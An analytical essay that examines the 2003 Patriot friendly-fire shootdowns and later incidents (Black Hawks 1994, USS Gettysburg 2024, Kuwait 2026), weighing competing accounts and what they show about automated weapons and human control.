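The most important change in any of these texts concerns the track that led to Lieutenant White's death. According to The Washington Post, Central Command's summary said two batteries each detected his aircraft and mistook it for a missile. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory also described a coalition aircraft classified as a ballistic missile, and Hawley called the F/A-18 "misclassified".

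In 2017 Hawley gave a different account, in which radar interference created a false track and the missile's own seeker then "found" the F/A-18. He wrote that White's aircraft was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

Hawley's essay doesn't mention that he had given a different account ten years earlier, in a 2007 report. The earlier wording may have been shorthand in an introduction, since that report was about training and design, not radar. He may also have learned more in between. The essay describes the track as "later attributable" to interference, which suggests that this explanation came after the first reports, but he gives no date and cites no document for it.

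The number of objects on the screens gives a rough check. Riggs's sources described two on the command centre's display, a missile and an unknown. There were two F/A-18s, so each object could have been a real aircraft, with no extra track. This suggests that the computer misclassified one of the aircraft as a missile. But Larry Lewis of CNA wrote that the Patriots had tracked both F/A-18s as unknowns. If both were still tracked that way when the Patriots fired, the ballistic missile was a third object, and Hawley's later version fits better.

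The check isn't decisive because a label can change. Riggs reported that the second F/A-18's label changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" on Alpha Battery's screen, and the label for White's aircraft could have changed the same way on Echo's.

The type of missile doesn't show whether Hawley's explanation is right either. His explanation requires a PAC-3 because it depends on that missile's seeker. Scharre wrote that both missiles were PAC-3s, and The EurAsian Times attributes the shootdown to a PAC-3 battery. But a PAC-3 could equally have hit an aircraft that the system had aimed it at from the start.

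### Postol's ghosts

Theodore Postol, the MIT critic of the Patriot, had proposed a way for such tracks to arise long before Hawley's essay. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides, worked through what happens when two Patriot radars in the same operating mode illuminate the same aircraft:

1. The first radar sends out a pulse and receives the echo. It calculates the aircraft's distance from the time the pulse took to return.
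2. A pulse from the second radar bounces off the same aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later.
3. The first radar treats this as an echo of its own pulse. Because it arrived later, the radar places a second object further away in the same direction.
4. At certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, this ghost appears to have the height, speed and rate of descent of a short-range ballistic missile.

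His example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Radio waves travel 30 km in that time, and a radar halves the distance because a pulse has to go out and come back. If the pulses travel paths of the same length, the ghost appears about 15 km beyond the aircraft. If an aircraft is 20 km from the radar at an altitude of 9 km, its ghost would be 35 km away along the same line of sight, at an altitude of nearly 16 km. An aircraft in level flight can therefore produce a ghost much higher than itself.

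Postol called this work a guess in its title, and he had to estimate where the batteries stood. He offered it as a general explanation for why Patriots fired on friendly aircraft, although the Tornado shootdown can be explained without a false radar target.

For the F/A-18, his idea falls between the official version and Hawley's. There was no incoming missile, but a real aircraft produced the signal. If that aircraft was White's, Central Command was partly right that the batteries had detected him, and wrong only about where the object was and how it moved. That would also make it less of a coincidence that an F/A-18 was close enough for the Patriot missile to find. Hawley did not describe the interference in enough detail to show whether he meant this mechanism.

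There is little dispute that Patriots produced false targets. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.? (2004)*, a short item on a "60 Minutes" investigation, Riggs described two kinds of mistake. Some of the missiles on the screens "didn't exist at all in time and space", and others were friendly American aircraft. Since both happened, evidence of false targets isn't enough to determine which kind of mistake killed White.

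### Why a false track changes the blame

A classifier is the part of the software that assigns a track to a category, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. Whether the classifier failed on 2 April depends on which account of the shootdown is correct.

| | The computer misclassified the F/A-18 | Interference created a false track |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The classifier put a real aircraft in the wrong category | The radar picture was wrong before classification began |
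| What the target's flight data would show | An aircraft's speed and height | Possibly a missile's speed and height |
| What a working IFF reply could do | Mark the track as friendly | Mark the aircraft as friendly, but not the false track |
| Likely remedy | Better criteria for recognising missiles | More separation between radars, and a check on what the seeker locks on to |

If interference created the track, the classifier may have worked correctly on false data. An object that moves like a ballistic missile should be classified as one, and a better classifier would have done so more confidently. White's death would then be a poor example of a machine that can't tell an aircraft from a missile, although writers commonly cite it as one.

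The difference also affects how much blame the operators deserve. Riggs thought that checking the flight data would have shown whether the target moved like a missile or an aircraft. In Hawley's later account, the track was false, so checking the data might have made the crew more certain that the target was a missile. His account therefore weakens the charge of automation bias, at least for this shootdown, although his own research did much to spread that charge.

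Hawley's version has a clear advantage because a false track explains why White's IFF didn't protect him, even though Scharre wrote that it was working. The official version needs another reason, such as the generally poor performance of Mode 4. But Central Command was summarising a formal investigation, while Hawley's explanation rests on sources that outsiders can't examine. The Tornado shootdown is a safer example for a writer who needs a clear case of misclassification.

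### Eleven ballistic missile engagements

Hawley also wrote in 2017 that "two out of 11 ballistic missile engagements were fratricides". Ten years earlier, he had correctly divided the same 11 engagements into nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Patriot did not classify the Tornado as a ballistic missile, and later in the 2017 essay Hawley describes that engagement as self-defence against an apparent anti-radiation missile.

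The mistake doesn't change the 18% error rate. But it puts the Tornado among the targets for which the Patriot most needed its automatic mode, so a reader could conclude that both shootdowns were failures of that mode.

The error rate looks different when the engagements are sorted by what the screen showed. Crews engaged ten apparent ballistic missiles, and one was a friendly aircraft, an error rate of 10%. They are known to have engaged one apparent anti-radiation missile, which was also a friendly aircraft. The Times reported that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war. If so, every anti-radiation missile symbol on a Patriot screen was false. One engagement is far too few to give a rate, but it suggests that anti-radiation missile alarms deserved much less trust than ballistic missile alarms.

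Patriot use can be counted in engagements, missiles or volleys. NBC News reported that American Patriot units fired 22 missiles in the war, and an appendix to the Defense Science Board summary lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15". These numbers don't contradict the 11 engagements, because several missiles or volleys can be fired at one target. But dividing the two shootdowns by missiles fired instead of engagements gives 9% rather than 18%.

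### The F-16 that fired first

Retellings omit or reverse the war's third friendly-fire incident more often than the others. In that incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he thought was targeting him. According to the Defense Science Board, he mistook the battery for an enemy surface-to-air missile system.

In an early report on 1 April 2003, StrategyPage wrote that the Patriot's fire control system had tagged an F-16 as hostile on 25 March, but that "a missile was not fired". This was true of the Patriot, but the report left out the missile that the F-16 had fired.

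The same item blamed a software flaw that made Patriots ignore friendly aircraft's IFF, and suggested that faulty IFF equipment was not a factor. The RAF board later found that the Tornado's IFF had failed. By mid-May, StrategyPage had replaced the software explanation with the claim that a Patriot on automatic skips the IFF query, which was equally wrong for the Tornado.

Later in April 2003 CBS News reported that the F/A-18 would be "the third known time" a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. That count must have included the F-16 incident as the Patriot's mistake, which was defensible if the system really had labelled the jet hostile. By February 2004 the claim had grown, and *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* stated that the system had attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times it was used.

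Those numbers most likely come from adding nine Iraqi missiles and three friendly-fire incidents. This counts the F-16's attack on a Patriot as a Patriot attack on an F-16, which raises the error rate from 18% (two of 11) to 25% (three of 12). The mistake need not have been deliberate. The Defense Science Board later wrote that the system was "involved in" three fratricides, which could mean either that it fired or that it was hit.

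Brookings similarly merged the incidents in 2022, writing that investigators had found automated functions to be a contributing factor in the Tornado's loss and "two other incidents of friendly fire". The public Defense Science Board summary contains no such finding for the F-16 incident, in which a pilot fired on friendly forces. Its criticism of the Patriot's automation covers the war as a whole.

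Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* claims in its headline that the aircraft and the battery "Fought Each Other", though only the aircraft is known to have fired. It also quotes Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote a history of the air war, as saying that many allied pilots thought the Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile. That fear might help explain a quick reaction to a radar warning.

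An account of the deaths can leave out the F-16 incident, but it belongs in any argument about the Patriot's reliability, because a misidentification is a failure even if no missile is launched. Government Executive reported that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, so the lack of a launch needs explaining as much as the misidentification does. Launchers on standby would explain it, but no public account gives their status.

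The incident also complicates the argument that human control is the solution. The pilot had full control of his weapon, yet he too acted within moments on what an instrument seemed to show.

### What happened to the soldiers

Reports on discipline seem to conflict mainly because they describe different stages. They mostly agree about the Tornado. The American Forces Press Service reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline by May 2004.

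Central Command announced that it would take no disciplinary action over the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley later disclosed that the Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. He then called "the reprimand" unwarranted, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the officer had received one, though Hawley wrote only that the board had recommended it.

A commander may have rejected the recommendation, but no public source describes such a decision. The evidence supports saying that the military announced no punishment, but not that nobody was blamed or that an officer was reprimanded.

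The difference between the board's recommendation and the outcome matters to Elish's argument that operators absorb the blame for failures they only partly controlled. The recommendation is a good example of this, but as far as anyone can tell, the institution stopped short of putting the blame on the operators.

White's family did not want the soldiers punished. His father Dennis, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not "hold these young men responsible". The AI Incident Database links to a 2007 Reuters report that White's widow had sued Raytheon, the manufacturer, arguing that it was liable. Accounts that cover only the disciplining of soldiers leave out her lawsuit.

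### How the shootdowns became AI incidents

The AI Incident Database describes the Tornado's loss in one sentence, in which the "American Air Force" fired on the recommendation of its Patriot system. Its entry on the F/A-18 refers to the "US Navy's Patriot missile system". Both attributions are wrong because the Army operated the batteries.

The mistake probably began in the database, because three of the sources it links to, The Times, The Washington Post and Brookings, do not assign the Patriots to either service. Each entry assigns the weapon to a service that flies aircraft, and the second assigns it to the victim's own service. The error matters here because Scharre and CSET both contrast the Army's way of running the Patriot with the Navy's way of running Aegis, and a reader who believes the Navy ran both will miss that contrast.

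The rest of the Tornado description can be traced more closely. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched after the track had met all the classification criteria. The journalist Kelsey Atherton's article for Brookings described the Americans as "acting on the recommendation of their computer-powered weapon". The database repeats this phrase but replaces "computer-powered weapon" with "Patriot missile system". Calling this a recommendation isn't unreasonable, but it adds the idea that the crew was following the system's advice.

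Atherton altered other parts of the British findings. He wrote that the board had concluded that the missile's "computer routines" enabled the error, whereas the Ministry described the causes in its published conclusion as "complex, many and various". He was also unsure whether the Tornado's transponder had failed or the battery had been unable to receive its signal, although the board found that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout.

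He thought automation was "likely sufficient on its own" to cause the shootdown, while adding that other systems might have prevented it. But the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, so the automation would not have caused the shootdown without the fault.

The description of the F/A-18 shootdown has a more complicated history, beginning with The Washington Post, which paraphrased Central Command's "launch status" as an order to launch two missiles. Brookings, citing a 2019 CNA report by Lewis, gave another version, in which the Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In the AI Incident Database, the system's error prompts "an operator to fire two missiles", and according to the entry's title, the pilot died "Upon Approval to Fire".

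Atherton's paraphrase of Lewis omits the order to the launchers and has a person approving a shot that Hawley's account attributes to the machine. Lewis had written in 2018 that the Patriot fired automatically at White's aircraft. Either he described the event differently a year later, or Atherton changed acceptance of the missile track into approval of a launch. The quoted words could fit either explanation.

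This change does affect the argument. If an operator approves a bad recommendation, human review has failed, and the remedy is a more careful reviewer. More careful review would not have helped an officer who set off an automatic launch while trying to prepare for one, because he misunderstood the system's settings.

The connection between the Patriot, a weapon from the 1980s, and a catalogue of AI incidents comes from Atherton's article. Its title refers to "military AI applications", and it presents the Patriot as a preview of how AI will fail in war. In 2004 the Times had written of a computer, not of AI. Both database entries link to Atherton's article. The entries have seven links to reports in total, but only five different reports, because those from Brookings and The Register appear in both.

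Atherton also used the Patriot to illustrate how hard it is to get accurate training data for machine learning. The Patriot's overly broad criteria resemble a data set that doesn't match the battlefield, but the comparison is loose because people had programmed those criteria. Rewriting them for the threat from Iraq would have been much easier than retraining a model whose rules nobody wrote.

The AI label is still defensible under a broad definition. Postol had already referred to the Patriot's "Artificial Intelligence Software" in one of his slides. In 2007 Hawley wrote that developers wanted to fix the system's errors with "increased use of artificial intelligence", which implies that it already used some. The AI Incident Database lists the 1983 nuclear false alarm as a similar incident, so its editors evidently don't limit the term to machine learning.

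The bigger distortion comes from the categories attached to the entries, which a machine assigned using a scheme developed at MIT. They list AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the risk. The scheme also has a category for human-computer interaction, which would have suited Hawley's reading better. Neither category covers a broken transponder, delayed radio equipment or a badly planned flight path. Someone who counts incidents by category will therefore count two AI failures, although the investigators found a combination of causes.

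A new friendly-fire case revived the comparison in 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters during combat with Iran. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew its conclusion while the investigation was still under way. It reported a general belief that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but also that anonymous sources had told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. If those sources were right, the closest precedent from 2003 would be the F-16 pilot's attack on a friendly battery, which most retellings leave out.

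## How much two shootdowns can show about autonomous weapons

The New Lines article draws a general warning about AI in weapons from a handful of accidents, and other writers have drawn the same warning from the 2003 shootdowns alone. Two accidents are enough to show that a crew with the power to hold fire may not use it, and that an order meant as preparation can launch missiles. They are much weaker evidence that automated weapons kill friendly forces more often than other weapons do, which is what a government choosing between weapons would want to know.

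### Cases chosen because they failed

Writers know so much about these two launches because three people died and the deaths led to official inquiries. No one holds an inquiry when a Patriot battery doesn't fire on a friendly aircraft. This is a problem for any argument that starts from what the failed batteries had in common, because the other batteries in Iraq may have had the same features.

If Patriots met 90% of friendly aircraft while in automatic firing mode, and the mode made no difference to the risk, there would still be an 81% chance that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. A writer who discovered that both had would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the mode is dangerous. The public record doesn't establish that both did, because the mode in the Tornado case is unknown.

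Bode and Watts have the same difficulty, since all five of their cases are failures. The detailed public records they relied on mostly exist because something went badly wrong.

Even a hand-picked case can show what is possible, so one counterexample refutes an official's promise that a person at the console will prevent a wrongful launch. Selecting cases doesn't undermine the explanation of the F/A-18 launch either. According to Hawley, the order to ready the launchers caused two missiles to fire because of how automatic mode works, and it would have done so at any battery with the same settings and a hostile track. The 2003 cases are also less hand-picked than they may seem, because they include every friendly aircraft that Patriots are known to have destroyed in that war.

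Selection can also hide failures. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, US Central Command's first announcement mentioned only that aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the ship had also fired at a second aircraft and missed. The Navy's investigation described the miss a year later. Mistakes that leave no wreckage are easy to keep out of the record, so the known cases are a minimum.

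### Whether a weapon with a crew counts

Critics can also object that a Patriot battery in 2003 had people at its consoles. Human Rights Watch treated comparable defences as forerunners of autonomous weapons, not examples of them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons more broadly, as any that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, even if a person supervises and can override them. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a person has selected.

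By the Pentagon's definition, the Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode. It was probably in automatic mode when it fired at Lieutenant White, and it may have been in semi-automatic mode when it fired at the Tornado. The two shootdowns therefore provide only one probable example of a death caused by an autonomous weapon in this sense, which is White's.

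A campaigner could reply that the presence of crews makes the shootdowns stronger evidence against autonomous weapons. If a weapon killed friendly airmen even with people there to stop it, it should be more dangerous without them. This is probably true of the Patriot in 2003. With nobody to keep the launchers on standby, a battery in automatic mode would have fired at the track near Karbala as soon as the computer classified it as hostile. It would also have fired at the Tornado at least as early as the Patriot crew did, and the aircraft needed more time.

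But the reply assumes everything else about the weapon stays the same. A newer system might receive data from the radar aircraft that had identified White's flight as friendly, or use narrower criteria for recognising missiles. It might also have faults that the Patriot didn't.

The 2003 shootdowns are most informative about weapons used in similar conditions. The Patriot had to classify fast objects from radar data, its crews expected an attack at any moment, and friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Many air defences face most of these conditions. A drone that searches for tanks has much less in common with the Patriot. It can usually wait, which makes removing people from the decision harder to justify, but its mistakes may be very different from the Patriot's.

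### The Black Hawks of 1994

People also shoot down friendly aircraft without any automated weapon. On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15s patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them and mistaken them for Iraqi gunships.

Defense Secretary William Perry summarised the Air Force board's findings that July. The pilots had misidentified the helicopters, and the crew of an E-3 radar aircraft had not intervened. Commanders had failed to integrate the Army's helicopter flights into the task force's operations. The IFF systems had also failed.

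Automation had a small part in this. Radar found the helicopters and electronic equipment queried them, but no computer labelled them hostile, and each pilot fired by hand. The Air Force later barred both pilots from flying duties for at least three years. According to TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, three members of the radar aircraft's crew faced similar punishments, which were harsher than any the military announced over the Patriot shootdowns.

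Perry's list overlaps heavily with the RAF board's list for the Tornado. Both include failed IFF and poor coordination between the people flying and the people defending the airspace. This overlap weakens any claim that automation made the 2003 deaths possible. The F-15 case also poses a problem for proposals that rely on giving people more time and better information, because the pilots could see the helicopters directly and were not under attack from them.

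The case shows only that fratricide can happen without automation. It doesn't show that automation adds no risk, because automation could still make such mistakes more frequent or harder to notice in time. It also doesn't show that a machine would have done better, since a computer that relied on the same IFF equipment would also have lacked the friendly reply.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

The Gettysburg case is closer to the Patriot cases, because a crew with a highly automated air defence system again mistook returning aircraft for missiles. The cruiser ran air defence for the strike group around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles.

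TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Gettysburg then fired at an F/A-18 that was approaching the carrier to land, and both aviators ejected before the missile hit. The crew of another F/A-18, about a minute behind, saw a second missile turn towards them. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet.

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. According to Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, the 152-page document found the incident entirely avoidable, much as the British coroner had found for the Tornado. Investigators held the captain responsible. His decision to shoot, they wrote, was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found a good deal wrong around him:

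- The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty did not know that it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble of its own.
- Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.
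- During the engagement, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The official press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is narrower. It blames too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues stepping in when they see a mistake. It doesn't mention faulty equipment. Yet on the same day a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

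The published accounts attribute the shots to the captain's decision and mention no automatic firing setting. Automation mattered earlier, when systems that should have matched friendly replies to tracks did not do so reliably. The case can therefore be used to blame either the software or the people. Those who blame the people can cite the finding, quoted by Task & Purpose, that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The RAF board published no criticism of the Patriot crew as severe as this.

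The second missile is a problem for Scharre's comparison of a person to a circuit breaker. People with the same mistaken understanding of the situation fired twice in quick succession, and investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, so a person or a system did eventually stop the firing.

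### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The official account of the March 2026 losses is much less detailed. CENTCOM attributed the loss of the three F-15Es to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missile batteries or fighters, and said the cause was under investigation. All six aviators survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list updated on 5 October, still attributes the losses only to friendly fire and does not identify the shooter or the weapon.

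Press reports have become more certain about what happened, without an official finding to support them. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not independently confirm The Wall Street Journal's report about the Kuwaiti fighter. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relayed the detail that a single fighter may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. By May, Military Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated the fighter's role as fact.

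The best public evidence of which weapon was used is unverified video, which TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) judged to show a close-range engagement, probably with a Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that in such a fight the radar can start tracking a target almost at once, point the missile at it and display a cue to shoot. The missile launches when the pilot pulls the trigger. If this is what happened, automation helped with the aiming, and a person made each of the three decisions to fire.

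The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He thought a ground controller might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing what he expected to see, but found even that hard to believe. TWZ also considered a deliberate attack, which would make the case useless as evidence about mistaken identity, but found that hard to believe too.

If one pilot did make the same mistake three times, this would be another case of a person repeating an error as a faulty machine might. It wouldn't refute Scharre's point that many different people are unlikely to make the same mistake, but it would show how much damage one person can do before anyone intervenes.

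### Four lessons from the same precedent

TWZ and Task & Purpose reported on the Gettysburg investigation without mentioning the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. But the loss of the F-15Es renewed interest in those cases, probably because it happened over Kuwait and many people at first suspected a Patriot.

New Lines Magazine put the 2003 shootdowns alongside Gettysburg in its article on the dangers of AI systems. It argued that the fog of war is a poor excuse for militaries with billion-dollar technology. It also claimed that past failures had been followed by a swift attempt to find the problem and apply the lessons. That claim is generous to the American military, which had not fixed Mode 4's known faults before 2003.

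The EurAsian Times used the same two shootdowns to suggest that air defence systems had hardly evolved since the Iraq War. It published before the reports of a Kuwaiti fighter appeared, and if those reports are right, the comparison no longer supports its conclusion. Norsk Luftvern's blog post *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) treated Kuwait as part of a pattern of coordination failures going back nearly four decades. TWZ included the Tornado in a survey that concluded, in its title, that such incidents are nothing new.

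The Patriot cases can illustrate all of these lessons because they involved automation, old equipment, bad coordination and human mistakes at once. Norsk Luftvern's lesson about coordination has the best support from the other cases, since official investigators found coordination failures in 1994 and 2024 as well as in 2003. Attributing the Kuwait case to coordination failure is a guess until the findings are published.

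### Error rates by firing mode

Showing that automatic firing is more dangerous would require two figures for each mode. The first is the share of encounters with friendly aircraft in which the battery fires on them, where an encounter means that a friendly aircraft is on the radar and within range while the battery is able to shoot. The second is the share of real threats that the battery fails to stop, which is needed because a weapon that never fired would otherwise count as the safest.

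Missed threats also kill people. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15E losses, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers, twice as many people as the Patriots had killed in 2003. Radar never detected the drone, according to an Army review obtained by the Associated Press and reported in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had heard an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike. Forces in the region intercepted most of the Iranian strikes, according to the same review, quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

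This miss would not count against either firing mode, since neither can engage something the radar hasn't found. A fair comparison would have to separate such cases from those in which a battery was tracking a threat but its crew took too long to approve a shot.

Invented figures show how the comparison would work.

| | Automatic mode | Semi-automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft hit per 100,000 encounters | 4 | 1 |
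| Detected missiles that get through, per 100 | 2 | 10 |

With these rates, semi-automatic mode saves three aircraft in every 100,000 friendly encounters but lets through eight more missiles in every 100. If a missile that gets through does as much harm as a lost aircraft, the two modes do equal harm at about 2,700 friendly encounters per enemy missile. Semi-automatic mode is better when that ratio is higher. Automatic mode is better under heavier attack, which is Hawley's reason for keeping it. Even a government that knew both error rates exactly would therefore need to predict this ratio to choose between the modes.

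The 18% figure and the sortie rate from 2003 can't replace these numbers, because they aren't rates per encounter, they combine the two modes, and they ignore missed threats. The record of nine missiles engaged and nine destroyed can't replace them either, because it excludes any missile that nobody engaged.

Separating the 2003 data by mode would be hard even with access to the classified reports. It would require knowing the setting for each type of target and whether the launchers were on standby. If Riggs's sources were right about the broken recorders, the battalion that shot down White may never have recorded much of this information.

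There were also only two shootdowns. Suppose investigators established that both happened in automatic mode, and that half of all encounters did too. If the mode made no difference, there would still be a 25% chance that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if less than about 22% of encounters had happened in automatic mode.

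Commanders use automatic mode when they expect ballistic missiles, which is also when crews are most likely to believe a missile symbol. Automatic mode could therefore have a worse record than other modes without causing the difference.

The Army could avoid this problem in a simulator by randomly assigning crews to one mode or the other and giving them the same mix of aircraft and missiles. But at the rates in the table, it would need about 400,000 friendly encounters in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No group of crews could complete that many, so testers would have to concentrate on the rare tracks that the system misidentifies, if they could reproduce them.
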